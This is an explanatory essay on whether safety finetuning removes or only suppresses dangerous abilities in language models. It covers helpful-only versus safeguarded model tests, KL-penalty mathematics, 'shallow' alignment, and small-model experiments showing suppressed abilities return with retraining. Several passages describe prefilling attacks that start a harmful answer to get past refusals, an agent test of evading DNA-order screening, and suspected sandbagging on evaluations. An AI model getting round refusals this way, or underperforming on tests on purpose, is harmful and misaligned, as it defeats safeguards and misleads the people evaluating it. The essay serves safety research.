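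Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only and fully trained versions of Claude Opus 5 could run a manipulative online influence campaign on their own. It reports that the helpful-only version "remained well below the capability needed" and that the fully trained version refused. The helpful-only result suggests that, for now, the model has little dangerous skill of this kind to hold back. But because the fully trained version never attempted the task, the results can't show whether harmlessness training weakened whatever skill the model had.

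The newest Claude pair doesn't allow this kind of comparison because the two releases in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) are one model under different safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were.

OpenAI gives each model one rating for each kind of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity, the company's highest level, and High for biology and chemistry. These ratings show how dangerous OpenAI considers each model, but they don't separate the effects of different stages of training.

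When developers publish a model's weights, outsiders can make a version without refusals and measure the "safety gap" between it and the original. OpenAI did something similar with its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them.

### One model under different safeguards

SecureBio has published some of the closest comparisons for models whose weights are private. Companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can get around that screening.

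For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested both the version OpenAI planned to launch and a helpful-only version of it, which SecureBio calls "railfree". The launch version refused the task outright. The helpful-only version set a new record, finding a known method on the large majority of its attempts, though SecureBio judged the method inconvenient to use.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026) covers more versions, which all share the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) but have different safeguards.

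| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology classifiers outside the model | Requests refused on the DNA screening test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | Off | 0% |
| First pre-release version | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Off | 100% |
| Three versions with production safeguards | On | 100% |

The helpful-only version scored 69.8% on the task, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only version at 72.8%. OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported that the first one almost never refused. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated launch configurations on November 6. Because the versions share a checkpoint, the update most likely changed how often the model refuses but not how well it can do the task. Confirming that would require a determined attempt to elicit the skill from the updated version.

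The 2.1% figure makes the first version look less safe than it was, because that version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio counts this as a partial safeguard at best, since a user might apply the same advice to a harmful sequence.

Refusal rates varied from 0% to 100%, but knowledge scores hardly varied. On the Virology Capabilities Test, four of the GPT-6.2 Astra versions had refusal-corrected scores between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Scores this close would be surprising if the safeguards had removed much knowledge of virology. They are also some of the better evidence on the alignment tax in a reasoning model, and they suggest that it is small in this field. However, the correction leaves out refused questions, so the scores can't show whether a version knows less about the subjects it refuses to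 discuss.

### How the results shape safeguards

Developers base their safeguards on what a model could do if it didn't refuse. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The rating depends on ability, so training the model to refuse more often would not lower it.

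Most of the safeguards that follow are outside the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the weights, restricted which staff could use them and monitored the model's work. It also added classifiers to the released product. These measures would make less sense if harmlessness training had removed the skill, because a thief who copied the weights would then gain little.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as a possible high risk. For those users, the model refuses a broader range of requests that could serve good or bad purposes. The same weights can therefore answer a request from one person and refuse it from another, so the training did not erase the knowledge behind those answers.

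Anthropic evidently doesn't believe that its finetuning has made Mythos 5.2 safe for everyone. The company gives the model only to organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, while Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, is open to everyone.

External safeguards are also easier to adjust than knowledge inside a model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many legitimate requests. It kept blocking work that could help someone cause harm, in areas such as virology and toxicology. A company that had deleted the biology knowledge from the model's weights could not have restored researchers' access this way.

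SecureBio argues that refusals by the model itself still matter, because attackers may get past classifiers and developers may turn them off for trusted users. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release in June, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Because refusals can be inconsistent, the ability that the helpful-only version showed is a better guide to the worst case than the launch version's refusal of one particular task.

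### Disputes about what the tests measure

Removing refusals does not guarantee that a model will perform as well as it can. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biological tests, and Mowshowitz worries that it may have recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reports that the model shows more signs of detecting evaluations. A helpful-only version could have the same problem, since a model can give a poor answer without refusing.

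SecureBio's results give some reason to doubt that explanation here. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on virology and human pathogens, the more sensitive subjects, and declined on general molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. A model hiding its dangerous skills would more likely show the opposite pattern. This doesn't rule out sandbagging on OpenAI's own tests, but uneven progress between models would explain the scores just as well.

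The more basic problem is that the tests are proxies. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a model must select every correct statement about a laboratory problem. This takes practical knowledge, but it is very different from guiding someone through months of work. The test also leaves out overtly hazardous material, so a high score shows that a model has kept knowledge close to what it refuses to discuss, but is weaker evidence that it has kept the refused knowledge itself.

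Developers have begun to use longer and more realistic tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several. In one, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have memorised the answers. In another, the model plans changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. In a third, it has to come up with new methods in computational biology. OpenAI calls this task "a useful proxy" for scientific creativity that could lead to dangerous research.

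Harmless stand-ins like these are useful for testing what training removes, because a fully trained model has little reason to refuse them. Developers could give the same task to that model and to a helpful-only version and compare their scores. But the comparison would cover only general skills. A task with harmless organisms might not reveal whether harmlessness training had weakened specific knowledge about dangerous ones.

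Small score differences between versions also need careful interpretation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models well. If two versions both score near the maximum, one could have lost some harder skills without the score showing it. The survey also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A gap of two or three points between a helpful-only version and a fully trained one may be noise.

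Anthropic's tests of automated AI research could easily rule out a higher level of risk only for models that scored below certain thresholds, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of its employees. Expert judgement can take more into account than a benchmark does, but it is much harder for outsiders to check.

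A helpful-only version differs from the released model in more than its refusals, because harmlessness training can also change how a model writes, how much detail it gives and when it expresses uncertainty. Anthropic's versions also came from different points in training, so some had more training on useful work than others. If a helpful-only version scores five points higher than the released model on questions that both answer, the released model may have lost some knowledge, or it may only have learned to give vaguer answers.

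## What the mathematics of the training objective implies

When test scores are ambiguous, we can also study the training objective. It is simple enough that we can work out on paper which model would do best on it, then compare that model with the one training started from.

### The ideal trained model

Theorists usually write β for the weight on the KL penalty, which Bai and colleagues called λ. For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, and let r(y) be that answer's score. Training looks for new probabilities p(y) that maximise

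average score − β × KL(p, p₀)

If training could set every probability freely and ran to perfection, it would arrive at

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), which is larger for better-scoring answers, then divided by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Substituting the definition of p* into the objective turns it into

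β × log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. KL is never negative and equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the objective is largest when p is p*.

Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists had derived it by 2007, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, Lambert, who teaches an online course on training from human feedback, calls the ideal model a "reward-tilted reference", meaning the starting model with its probabilities shifted toward high-scoring responses.

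Suppose, with invented figures, that a starting model responds to a dangerous request with accurate instructions 60% of the time, faulty instructions 30% of the time, and a refusal 10% of the time. Accurate and faulty instructions get the same score, and refusals get a higher one. With β = 1, the ideal trained model would behave as follows.

| Refusal's lead in score | Complies | Gives accurate instructions | Gives faulty instructions |
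|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| 2.2 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.027% | 0.014% |

For a lead of 5 points, exp(5) is about 148, so refusal's weight rises from 0.10 to 14.8 while compliance keeps its weight of 0.90. Compliance's share is then 0.90/15.7, or about 5.7%.

If refusal outscored compliance by less than 2.2 points, compliance would still be more likely. Yang and colleagues warn about this case, in which the starting model favors the rejected answer too strongly. Such a model still has the best balance between score and drift under this objective, so the result isn't a failure of training.

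### Why the content of a harmful answer can survive

In every row of the table, accurate instructions are twice as common as faulty ones. To see why, divide the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b. Z cancels, which leaves

p*(a)/p*(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If the two scores are equal, the last factor is exp(0), which is 1, and the ratio is the same as before training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that this holds for every value of β, so weakening the penalty does not change the ratio. The paper studies why trained models lose variety, but the result also applies to harmful answers. In the example, the model complies far less often after training, but when it does comply, it is right exactly as often as before.

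The same cancellation applies partway through an answer. If a harmful answer has already begun and every way of finishing it would get the same score, the tilt multiplies the probability of every ending by the same factor. That factor cancels, and the model continues with exactly the starting model's probabilities.

Equal scores are a strong assumption, however. The preference model learned to score the more harmful of two answers lower, so it may well score a vague harmful answer above a detailed one. If faulty instructions scored one point higher than accurate ones in the example, the share of compliant answers that were accurate would fall from 67% to 42%. The model would only have shifted toward worse answers it could already write, but on a test this would look like lost knowledge. A preference for competent answers, learned from the helpfulness data, would have the opposite effect.

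### Why the KL penalty is not what preserves abilities

Bai and colleagues set the KL penalty too low for it to be what protects a model's knowledge. At their β of 0.001, if refusal scores 5 points higher than compliance, its odds are multiplied by exp(5,000), a number with more than 2,000 digits. GX-Chen and colleagues work out a milder case with the same β, in which a lead of only 0.1 makes one of two initially equally likely answers more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. A model that fully optimized the objective would therefore, in practice, never comply with a request for which refusal scored even slightly higher. Real HH models sometimes do comply with such requests, so their training must have stopped well short of that optimum.

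A β this small also makes the equal-score result fragile. A preference model rarely gives two different texts exactly the same score, and a difference of 0.01 would shift their relative odds by a factor of about 22,000. At the true optimum, the few harmful answers left would therefore look nothing like the starting model's usual mix of harmful answers.

Something else must explain what survives finetuning, most likely the fact that training is finite. The model learns only from its own answers. Once it refuses 999 times in 1,000, it almost never produces two harmful answers that training could compare, so training has little chance to change which harmful answer it would give. Lambert notes that a model that learns from its own samples tends to stay close to the starting model, even without a penalty for moving away from it.

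*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward a single kind of answer to reward maximisation itself; the KL penalty only opposes that pressure. It also finds that, under idealised learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities changes at a steady rate. In the simplest version of such a model, that rate is the difference in their scores. After training for a time t, the ratio has shifted by a factor of exp(t × difference), which is what the ideal formula gives for β = 1/t. Stopping early therefore has the effect usually credited to the penalty, and answers with equal scores again keep their ratio.

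Developers have a good reason to stop training early, because an assistant trained all the way to the optimum would mostly have learned to exploit the preference model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate preference model on each half, and used one to train assistants and the other to check them. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the assistant had begun to exploit that model's mistakes.

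The formula also assumes that training can change each answer's probability separately. In a neural network, all answers depend on the same weights, so making one less likely changes the probabilities of others too. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning in practice concentrates on some of the high-probability answers in the ideal distribution and neglects the rest. Probability ratios that the formula keeps fixed can therefore change in practice, and changing a shared weight to produce refusals could damage some knowledge. But shared weights can also protect knowledge, because the chemistry needed for a dangerous answer overlaps with the chemistry in thousands of harmless ones, and helpfulness training rewards getting those right.

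The mathematics describes a model's outputs, not what the model stores. Suppose that training reduced the probability of a correct harmful answer to one in 10^40. Sampling would practically never produce that answer, but the weights might still contain every fact in it, or none of them. A suppressed ability differs from a removed one in how much training it takes to relearn, and nothing in p* corresponds to that amount.

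### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that, for much of each training run, the preference score rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

They explain this by considering training that changes a model's probabilities by a small amount d. The score should rise in proportion to d, because nobody had optimised the starting model for that score and there was room to improve in many directions. KL starts at its minimum, zero, so for small changes it grows in proportion to d². The gain in score is therefore proportional to √KL, and doubling the gain quadruples KL.

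The tilting formula leads to the same relation. If the scores of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ideal model's gain is exactly

gain in average score = σ × √(2 × KL)

With σ = 1, a KL of 2 gives a gain of 2 points and a KL of 8 gives a gain of 4. Bai and colleagues found a straight line between reward and the square root of KL, and took it as a sign that the model changes only slightly during most of training. The bell-curve case weakens that inference, because when rewards follow a bell curve the line stays straight however far the model moves. At a KL of 8, the trained model's typical answer is about 3,000 times as probable as it was before training.

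They also noticed a similarity to rejection sampling, which keeps the best of several answers from an unchanged model. Keeping the top k of N answers gives a KL of about log(N/k), or about 2.8 for the best of 16. Earlier results on summarising text show a similar curve for this method. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares best-of-N selection with exponential tilting, using 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, and finds that true reward grows along the same kind of curve under both as the number of comparisons increases.

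Rejection sampling can't teach a model anything, since the unchanged model wrote every candidate. If reinforcement learning acts like rejection sampling, then most of HH finetuning selects among things the model could already say. Bai and colleagues tentatively suggest using the straight part of the line to define this kind of training and treating departures from it as possible new skills. Pure selection would produce a straight line, but the mathematics also allows a model to learn a new skill at a rate that keeps the line straight.

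### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have since studied this question in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the final answer and no preference model is needed. Much of the argument concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Reinforcement learning reliably improves pass@1. If it only makes existing abilities more dependable, the base model's pass@k should catch up as k grows.

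*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, in which base models overtook the trained ones when both had hundreds of attempts per problem. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

Later experiments mostly agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained version solved 19 of those 20 and no others. The team cancelled a longer and more expensive training run because of this result.

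Researchers have also tested how small an intervention can reproduce the gains. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its reasoning close to that of the trained model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers used the trained model to pick the words at a few decision points and the base model to write the rest, and recovered most of the trained model's accuracy.

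The main evidence for new abilities comes from longer training. A recipe called ProRL uses many more steps, a broad mix of tasks and periodic resets of the starting model in the KL penalty, and its developers report that it expands what a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* acknowledges that it didn't test this recipe. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also finds that sustained training adds a modest but real gain in reasoning, along with a much larger effect from better formatting. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites work arguing that models acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones.

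Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new knowledge. *What Outcome RL Buys* counts a gain only if the base model finishes eight attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong. Fewer gains would qualify if the limit were 64 attempts. More attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right number by bad reasoning, which makes the base model look better than it is. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that conflicting findings often reflect differences in how well the base model already fits the task.

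The strict mathematical version of the selection view is correct that training on a model's own answers can't reach an answer whose starting probability is exactly zero. This rules out little, because a language model gives almost every string of words some probability. If a base model gets each step of a five-step solution right 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, which for practical purposes means never. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed 59% of the time. It can then solve a problem that it couldn't before, even though nothing in the solution is new. Long training on hard problems could produce many gains of this kind.

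HH finetuning requires much less than training on mathematics does. A base model's training data contains many refusals, and declining a request doesn't require a long chain of steps. So even if prolonged training on mathematics builds new skills, harmlessness training could still mostly select among behaviors the base model can already produce.

### A change in the first few words

If harmlessness training selects an existing behaviour, it may need to change very little of each answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), using 330 harmful instructions on Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. The finetuned Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

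The researchers then gave the *base* models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal and let them write the rest. Without an opening, Llama's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma's to 85.4%. When the answer began "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, nearly as low as those of the safety-trained models. Text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, and the base models had learned this from ordinary documents.

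To find out whether finetuning had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each base model and its finetuned version at every token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later, a pattern they call "shallow safety alignment". They also started the finetuned models' answers with the opening of a harmful reply. As this opening got longer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

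This is close to what the equal-score argument predicts for an answer that has already begun. Finetuning had changed how the models opened their answers far more than how they continued from a different opening. A GPT-4 judge rated only whether the completions were harmful, so the experiment is better evidence that the models complied again than that they regained their skill.

Qi and colleagues give two reasons for the pattern. First, people who write example answers for a model to imitate don't start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so training never penalises the model for writing it.

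### Why training stops near the surface

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 look for the cause in the gradients, the signals that tell training which way to adjust each weight.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, tracks how harmful the finished answer will be on average, given the words so far. Each new token can raise or lower this expected harm. Young proves that the training signal at a token depends on how strongly the choice of that token affects expected harm. Once the earlier words have settled whether the answer is harmful, later tokens can't change the expected harm and contribute no signal. Young calls the point where this happens the "harm horizon".

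A token's "harm information" is the average squared change in expected harm at that token, and these values add up to the total variance of harm over a whole answer. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful (scored 1) and half are harmless (scored 0), so the variance is 0.25. If the first token determines whether the answer is harmful, its harm information is 0.25 and that of every other token is 0. If the first token only moves the expected harm from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, its harm information is 0.16, and the remaining 0.09 is left for later tokens. When the pressure to avoid harm is weak, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to its harm information, which would explain the pattern that Qi and colleagues measured.

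Young concludes that standard training can't produce deep alignment however well developers carry it out. This conclusion is too strong for real answers, because their harmfulness often depends on details that come late, such as whether the instructions are specific enough to use. The calculation also treats each position as if it had its own weights, but in a real network, training aimed at the first word can also change the fiftieth. Young acknowledges that the theory covers outputs and not internal states, and that finite training may not reach the equilibrium it describes.

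*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a harm score and applies both to training on example refusals and to direct preference optimisation. A base model tends to continue in whatever direction a text has taken. If it gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 10% and then gives a later word 99%, the usual training penalty is 2.3 for the first word and only 0.01 for the later one, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from the later word.

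Their proof assumes that the base model assigns each later word a probability near 1. When they measured two Llama models, the average probability rose sharply after the opening but levelled off around 0.5. They argue that this is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do, but it means the training signal from later words is weaker, not absent. They also show that a model can switch from refusing to complying long after its first few words if harmful text appears later in the answer.

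In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) emphasise the role of position. Early words influence everything that follows, so they receive training signal from many later predictions, while a late word receives it only from its own. In a Llama 3.1 model, the researchers measured a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the start of answers and 0.5 later on, so this finetuning also changed the rest of the answer, but less strongly. The tokens that the base model still favoured were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, and were seldom explicitly harmful.

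The data may also be partly responsible. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate team (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that the difference between preferred and rejected answers often lies in their early tokens. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet established how much each contributes.

### Training that reaches further into an answer

Finetuning need not be shallow. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin harmfully and then return to a refusal, which moved it further from the base model at later positions and often made it more robust. Young shows that, in the ideal case, such training adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of turning back. If the base model would turn back 1% of the time, adding 5 raises that to about 60%. This is the same tilt as in the worked example, applied in the middle of an answer, and it likewise removes no knowledge.

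In one experiment, Bach and colleagues made a finetuned Llama model more resistant to attack without any further training. While the model wrote its answer, they lowered the probability of every token that the base model rated as more likely than the finetuned one did. The success rate of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The model's score on a broad exam of academic subjects fell from 68.0 to 66.8, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of fact recall, rose from 51.6 to 52.4. The weights never changed, so whatever harmful knowledge they contained was still there. Safe behaviour throughout an answer is therefore no better evidence that harmful knowledge has been removed than a refusal at the start. When the team built the same idea into training, attack success fell by between 48% and 98% across several Llama and Qwen models, and the models kept their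 general abilities.

Reasoning before answering may be another route. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to reason about safety. After this training, the model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout its answers to harmful prompts and low on general prompts. One would expect this pattern from a model that has learned when to behave differently.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the shallowness instead. Its model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then makes a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision or, in a second version, a safe reply. On attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the share of safe answers from a Llama 3.1 model rose from 59.9% to 90.4% with the first version and 92.9% with the second. Most of the change from the base model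 was in the short deliberation before the reply. Even before training, forcing the decision to "refuse" produced a safe reply every time, so the model could already refuse, and training had to improve when it did so. Training also roughly doubled refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest, from 10.0% to 20.4% and 21.6%, while average scores on general abilities stayed within a point of their starting values.

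## Controlled experiments in small models with known abilities

When a finetuned chatbot fails at a task, outsiders usually can't be sure that the base model could do it. Researchers avoid this problem by building small models, with at most about 100 million weights, and choosing everything the models learn. They know which abilities a model has before finetuning, so they can check what happens to each one. A fair test of whether finetuning removed an ability also requires a second model that never had it, and small models take little enough compute that researchers can train one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also defines complete removal by comparison with such a model.

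### Reading an ability from inside the model

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, considered three things finetuning might do to an unwanted ability: delete it, add a small transformation on top of it, or strengthen another ability that the model uses instead. All three could produce the same answers, so the team needed a definition of capability that didn't depend on the final answer.

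They split each input into an instruction, such as "count the a's", and the data to apply it to, such as a string of letters. A model has the capability if, for every input of that kind, a linear map can read the correct result from at least one layer:

linear readout of some layer = correct result for the data

A linear map only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer. This restriction matters because a more powerful map might do the counting itself. The definition also applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder works only up to the largest number that fits in 8 bits.

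Under this definition, a model can have a capability and still get every answer wrong. The definition is therefore useful for detecting suppressed abilities, though the model may be unable to use a result that the readout recovers.

### Learning to count by adding one

The team worked with two kinds of model that count letters. They made the first with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer (the standard design for language models), so they knew exactly how it counted. The second kind had about 3 million weights and learned five counting and locating tasks from strings generated by an artificial grammar.

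The researchers then took models that could count *a*'s and finetuned them to count *b*'s instead. In some of the finetuning data, they created a shortcut by including exactly one more *b* than *a*. For a string with seven *a*'s and eight *b*'s, a model can get the right answer by counting the *a*'s and adding one. If it does the same on a string with seven *a*'s and three *b*'s, it will answer 8 instead of 3. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a "wrapper" around the old ability, which the model still uses.

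The table gives results for the grammar-trained models after 10,000 steps of finetuning. Before finetuning, all of them counted *a* almost perfectly.

| Share of earlier counting practice on *b* | Shortcut in the finetuning data | Correct on *b* where the shortcut works | Correct on *b* where it fails | Correct on *a* where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never works | 79.7% | 99.8% | 10.2% |
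| 0.1% | Always works | 100% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 30% | Never works | 95.4% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 30% | Always works | 100% | 19.6% | 41.2% |

With little practice on *b* and a shortcut that always worked, the model learned only the shortcut. More surprisingly, the model in the last row could already count *b* before finetuning, but it mostly stopped doing so once adding one was enough. In three of the four rows, a tester who looked only at the answers would also conclude that the model had lost most of its ability to count *a*.

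### Finding the old ability again

Jain and colleagues checked this by pruning (deleting parts of a network). They picked the neurons whose removal should most improve the counting of *a*. In models that had very little training on *b* before learning it in small steps, deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on *a* and reduced performance on *b*. In a Tracr model finetuned with the shortcut, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on *a* by over 60%.

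Deleting a few neurons can hardly teach a model to count, so the ability must have been there already. However, the researchers used examples of the old task to choose which neurons to delete, so the pruned model could have scored well by guessing, such as by always giving the most common count. They ruled this out in the Tracr models because those models still gave a range of answers after pruning.

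Linear readouts supported the same conclusion. In most conditions, they recovered the number of *a*'s about as accurately from the finetuned models as from the originals. Accuracy dropped clearly only when the model had been trained very little on *b* and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was higher.

The team also retrained the models to count *a*. Models with a lot of earlier training on *b* counted *a* well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with very little took about 3,000. A comparison model that had only ever been trained to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

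For the well-practised models, restoring the ability therefore took between 2% and 22% as many steps as teaching it, a clear case of suppression. For the other models, it took two thirds as many. The real reduction in steps was probably larger, because the comparison model had the advantage of a higher learning rate, but the two-thirds result is still much weaker evidence that the ability had survived intact.

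In a variation closer to safety training, the team trained models to give a wrong answer whenever the instruction was to count *a*. These models relearned the task about as quickly as the others, and the team could still recover the correct count with linear readouts. In another test, a model had learned three symbols for the same counting task, and the team finetuned it using only one. Given either of the other two, it still counted *a* perfectly, provided it had practised counting *b* enough beforehand.

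### Removing plot twists from children's stories

Counting letters is very different from writing, so Jain and colleagues repeated the tests on models with 91 million weights trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models could write several coherent paragraphs and follow instructions to include features such as dialogue or a plot twist. The team tried to remove the plot twists by finetuning, then measured how quickly they came back.

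Leaving stories with twists out of the finetuning data did not reliably stop the models from writing twists. They still wrote one at least 44% of the time when asked, according to an automatic classifier that was right about 92% of the time. A stricter method also paired stories that had no twist with the instruction to write one, so the model learned to ignore that instruction. This lowered the rate to 12%, the same as for a comparison model that was never trained on a story with a twist.

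The researchers then trained both models on stories with twists.

| Steps of retraining | Strictly finetuned model | Model that never saw twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

After 30 steps of retraining, the finetuned model wrote stories with twists more often than the comparison model did after 300. The two had written them about equally often before retraining, so only the retraining revealed the difference. The percentages are noisy, and another finetuned model fell from 88% to 50% between steps 30 and 300. But the comparison model never became as good as the finetuned models at predicting the text of these stories, even after it had caught up in how often it wrote them.

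### When finetuning did real damage

High learning rates could destroy an ability. After finetuning at the highest rate, the Tracr model no longer attended to the letter *a*, and gentle retraining did not restore its ability to count. In the grammar-trained models, their highest rate made the old count harder to read from inside the model, but retraining still restored the ability.

The safe learning rate also depended on the task. Another Tracr model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and then reading off the right one. Only the lowest of the four learning rates left the sorting step intact, whereas the counting model could recover from finetuning at a rate 100 times as high.

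Damage was also worse when the model had to learn a skill it had barely practised. Base models can already write refusals, so this is some reassurance that harmlessness training leaves abilities in place. Finetuning that also teaches difficult new skills may do more damage.

### Separating a task from its object

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language that includes a choice between helping and refusing, which counting experiments lack. They start from the observation that a request's danger depends on its task and object together. Designing a bomb is dangerous, but designing a bicycle or giving the history of bombs is harmless.

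In their artificial language, a task is a rule for replacing each symbol with another, and the object is a string of 15 to 25 symbols. Of the ten tasks used in safety training, eight counted as safe with one type of string and two with the other. The models, again with about 3 million weights, first learned to carry out every task. In safety training they learned to keep carrying out safe combinations of task and string and to answer unsafe ones with a blank symbol, which stood for a refusal.

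The team compared three training methods: imitation of the preferred answers, direct preference optimisation, and a simple form of unlearning that also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer. All three produced models that were at least 98% accurate on safe requests and refused at least 99% of unsafe ones. With all three, the model's internal numbers for safe and unsafe inputs separated into two clusters, which were further apart with preference optimisation and unlearning than with imitation.

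To find the cause, the researchers subtracted a layer's weights before safety training, W, from its weights afterwards. The difference, ΔW, had almost no effect on safe inputs and a much larger one on unsafe inputs. Its outputs also lay mainly in directions that W hardly used. As a simplified example, suppose a layer outputs three numbers and W always leaves the third at zero. If ΔW puts a large number there whenever a request is unsafe, later layers can use it as a signal to refuse. The first two numbers don't change, so what the model had computed about the request is still available.

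Jain and colleagues describe this as moving unsafe inputs into a "null space". Their measurements support only the claim that the new directions are ones the *original layer* could hardly produce. The term doesn't mean that these inputs have no effect on the rest of the model, since later layers must respond to the signal in some way for the model to refuse.

Replacing the layer's weights with W + α × ΔW gives better evidence that ΔW causes the refusals. Raising α from 0 to 1 gradually separated the two clusters. Raising it above 1 made the model trained by imitation harder to trick, and that model still did well on safe requests.

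They also tested unsafe requests that named a task using a symbol that safety training had left out. Models carried out the task with 92% to 100% accuracy, depending on the method and learning rate, and ΔW had little effect. Even the model trained by unlearning could still do tasks it normally refused.

However, the design made this outcome likely. Six of the ten tasks were safe with one type of string and unsafe with the other, so a model that lost the ability to do them would have failed on safe requests. A model could lose a fact that is useful only for causing harm and still handle safe requests.

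### Newer experiments

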